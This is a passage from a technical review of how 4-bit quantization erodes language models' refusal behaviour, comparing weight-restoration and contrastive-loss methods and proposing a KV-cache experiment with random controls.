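At the highest temperature, AWQ raised Llama 2's rate from 29.8% to 37.1%. (The 42.4% that the paper's text quotes for this temperature belongs, in its breakdown by setting, to a case where the original rate was 25.1%.)

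On average, the 16-bit weights eliminated 97% of the increase in Llama 2 and 90% in Gemma. Llama 2's helpfulness had also fallen slightly, but the 16-bit weights hardly changed it. This is what one would expect if refusal depended on its own set of weights.

However, the paper does not give the share of weights that stayed in 16 bits. At the method's default of 60%, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and could hardly be called a 4-bit model. Keeping a random 60% of weights in 16 bits would also remove about 60% of any first-order shift, because it would remove 60% of the error terms on average, but the experiment had no random control. If most weights did return to 16 bits, it is odd that helpfulness did not recover as well.

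With selected weights in 16 bits and the rest in 8, Llama 2's average attack success was 22.5%, lower than the original model's 24.6%. Restoring precision should return a model to its original behavior, not make it safer, so differences of about two points in these results may be noise.

### Choosing the rounding with a contrastive loss

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, keep every layer's weights and activations at 4 bits and try to make the rounding less harmful. Their method builds on OSTQuant, which multiplies the weights by a matrix T and the activations by its inverse before rounding:

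WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

The product is the same in exact arithmetic, but T changes how much error rounding causes and where. OSTQuant picks its rotations and scalings so that the quantized model's outputs stay close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also use the base model, from before the chat and safety training. Their loss is

KL(p_chat ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_Q).

The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions p_Q toward the chat model's, but only on the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second pushes them away from the base model's on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The best setting was α = 0.75. Calibration used 128 Wikipedia passages and no safety data. It took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

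The loss has no lower bound when it covers all tokens and α = 1, although the paper claims it is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 50% and the chat model 5%, pushing the quantized model's probability for "Sure" toward zero lowers the loss without limit. The experiments show this effect, with perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B rising to 69,031 when α = 1 and the loss was not restricted to selected tokens. With the restriction, perplexity stayed at 8.43, so the restricted loss works in practice, though it has no lower bound either.

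| Model | Measure | Original | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety test | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| | Mean of 11 capability tests | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safety test | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| | Mean of 11 capability tests | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | Safety test | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| | Mean of 11 capability tests | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

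In Llama 3.1, the contrastive loss recovered half the lost safety score without reducing capability. In the other two models, the safety gains were under a point, and capability fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points relative to OSTQuant. The Llama 3.1 gain may be partly luck, because the researchers compared values of α and the number of tokens on the same model and test, and the safety score rose and fell by as much as two points between neighboring settings.

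The safety test, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions, which can miss a loss of refusal. Wee and colleagues tested refusal directly only on AdvBench with Qwen2 7B. Their build had the lowest attack success rate of the quantized models compared there.

Their comparison of four losses in the same framework is more useful for numerical analysis. Minimizing the squared error of the output gave the smallest numerical error on Wikipedia text (0.437, compared with 0.456 for the contrastive loss), but also the lowest safety score (57.2). It had the lowest MMLU accuracy too, although the four MMLU scores were within 0.6 points of each other.

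### An experiment that would join the two approaches

| Method | How it chooses | Random control | Refusal tested | Error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El arar and colleagues | Condition numbers of sums and activations | No | No | Yes |
| LAMP | Sensitivity of the softmax | Yes | No | Yes, for each softmax |
| LampAttention | Sensitivity of the softmax, by block | No | No | Yes, for each softmax |
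| Q-resafe | Gradient of reply likelihood | No | Yes | No |
| Contrastive loss | Difference between chat and base model | Not applicable | In one model | No |

The KV cache is probably the best place to combine numerical error analysis with work on refusal. Rounding the keys changes the attention scores, and LAMP's criterion ranks this kind of error. Xu and colleagues restored many refusals by keeping whole layers of the cache in 16 bits, but they found those layers by trial rather than calculation.

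Mistral-7B would be a good test model, because a 4-bit cache cost it many refusals but hardly changed its perplexity. For an experiment, the program can keep both a 4-bit and a 16-bit copy of every key, so the change Δz_j that rounding causes in each score is known exactly. It would then use the 16-bit key for a fixed share of the scores, say 1%, 5% or 20%, chosen in one of three ways:

- by numerical effect, taking the largest values of 2p_j(1 − p_j)|Δz_j|
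- by effect on refusal, taking the largest values of |(∂m/∂z_j) · Δz_j|, where m is the margin between openings that refuse and openings that comply
- at random.

Choosing 5% at random should, to first order, recover about 5% of the change in the margin. If the numerical rule does much better, error analysis can locate the damage without any information about refusal. If only the rule based on m does much better, the damage is concentrated in a few places, but finding them requires knowing the behavior. The same runs should include mathematics problems and harmless questions, because if a rule restores mathematics and refusal equally well, the damage it repairs is general rather than specific to refusal.

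The experiment should count the prompts on which a method restores the original model's decision to refuse or comply, and compare that count with the number of prompts whose outcome changes between repeated runs of the same build. The refusal rate would be a poor measure of success because a method could raise it by removing only the errors that favor compliance. The errors that favor refusal would remain, and the model would refuse more often than the original did.

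The same design works for weights if E_ij · ∂m/∂W_ij replaces the term for the keys. It should also include a reverse test that starts with the original model and rounds only the selected weights. If these weights are the fragile part, rounding them alone should reproduce most of the loss in refusals, and rounding an equal number of random weights should not.
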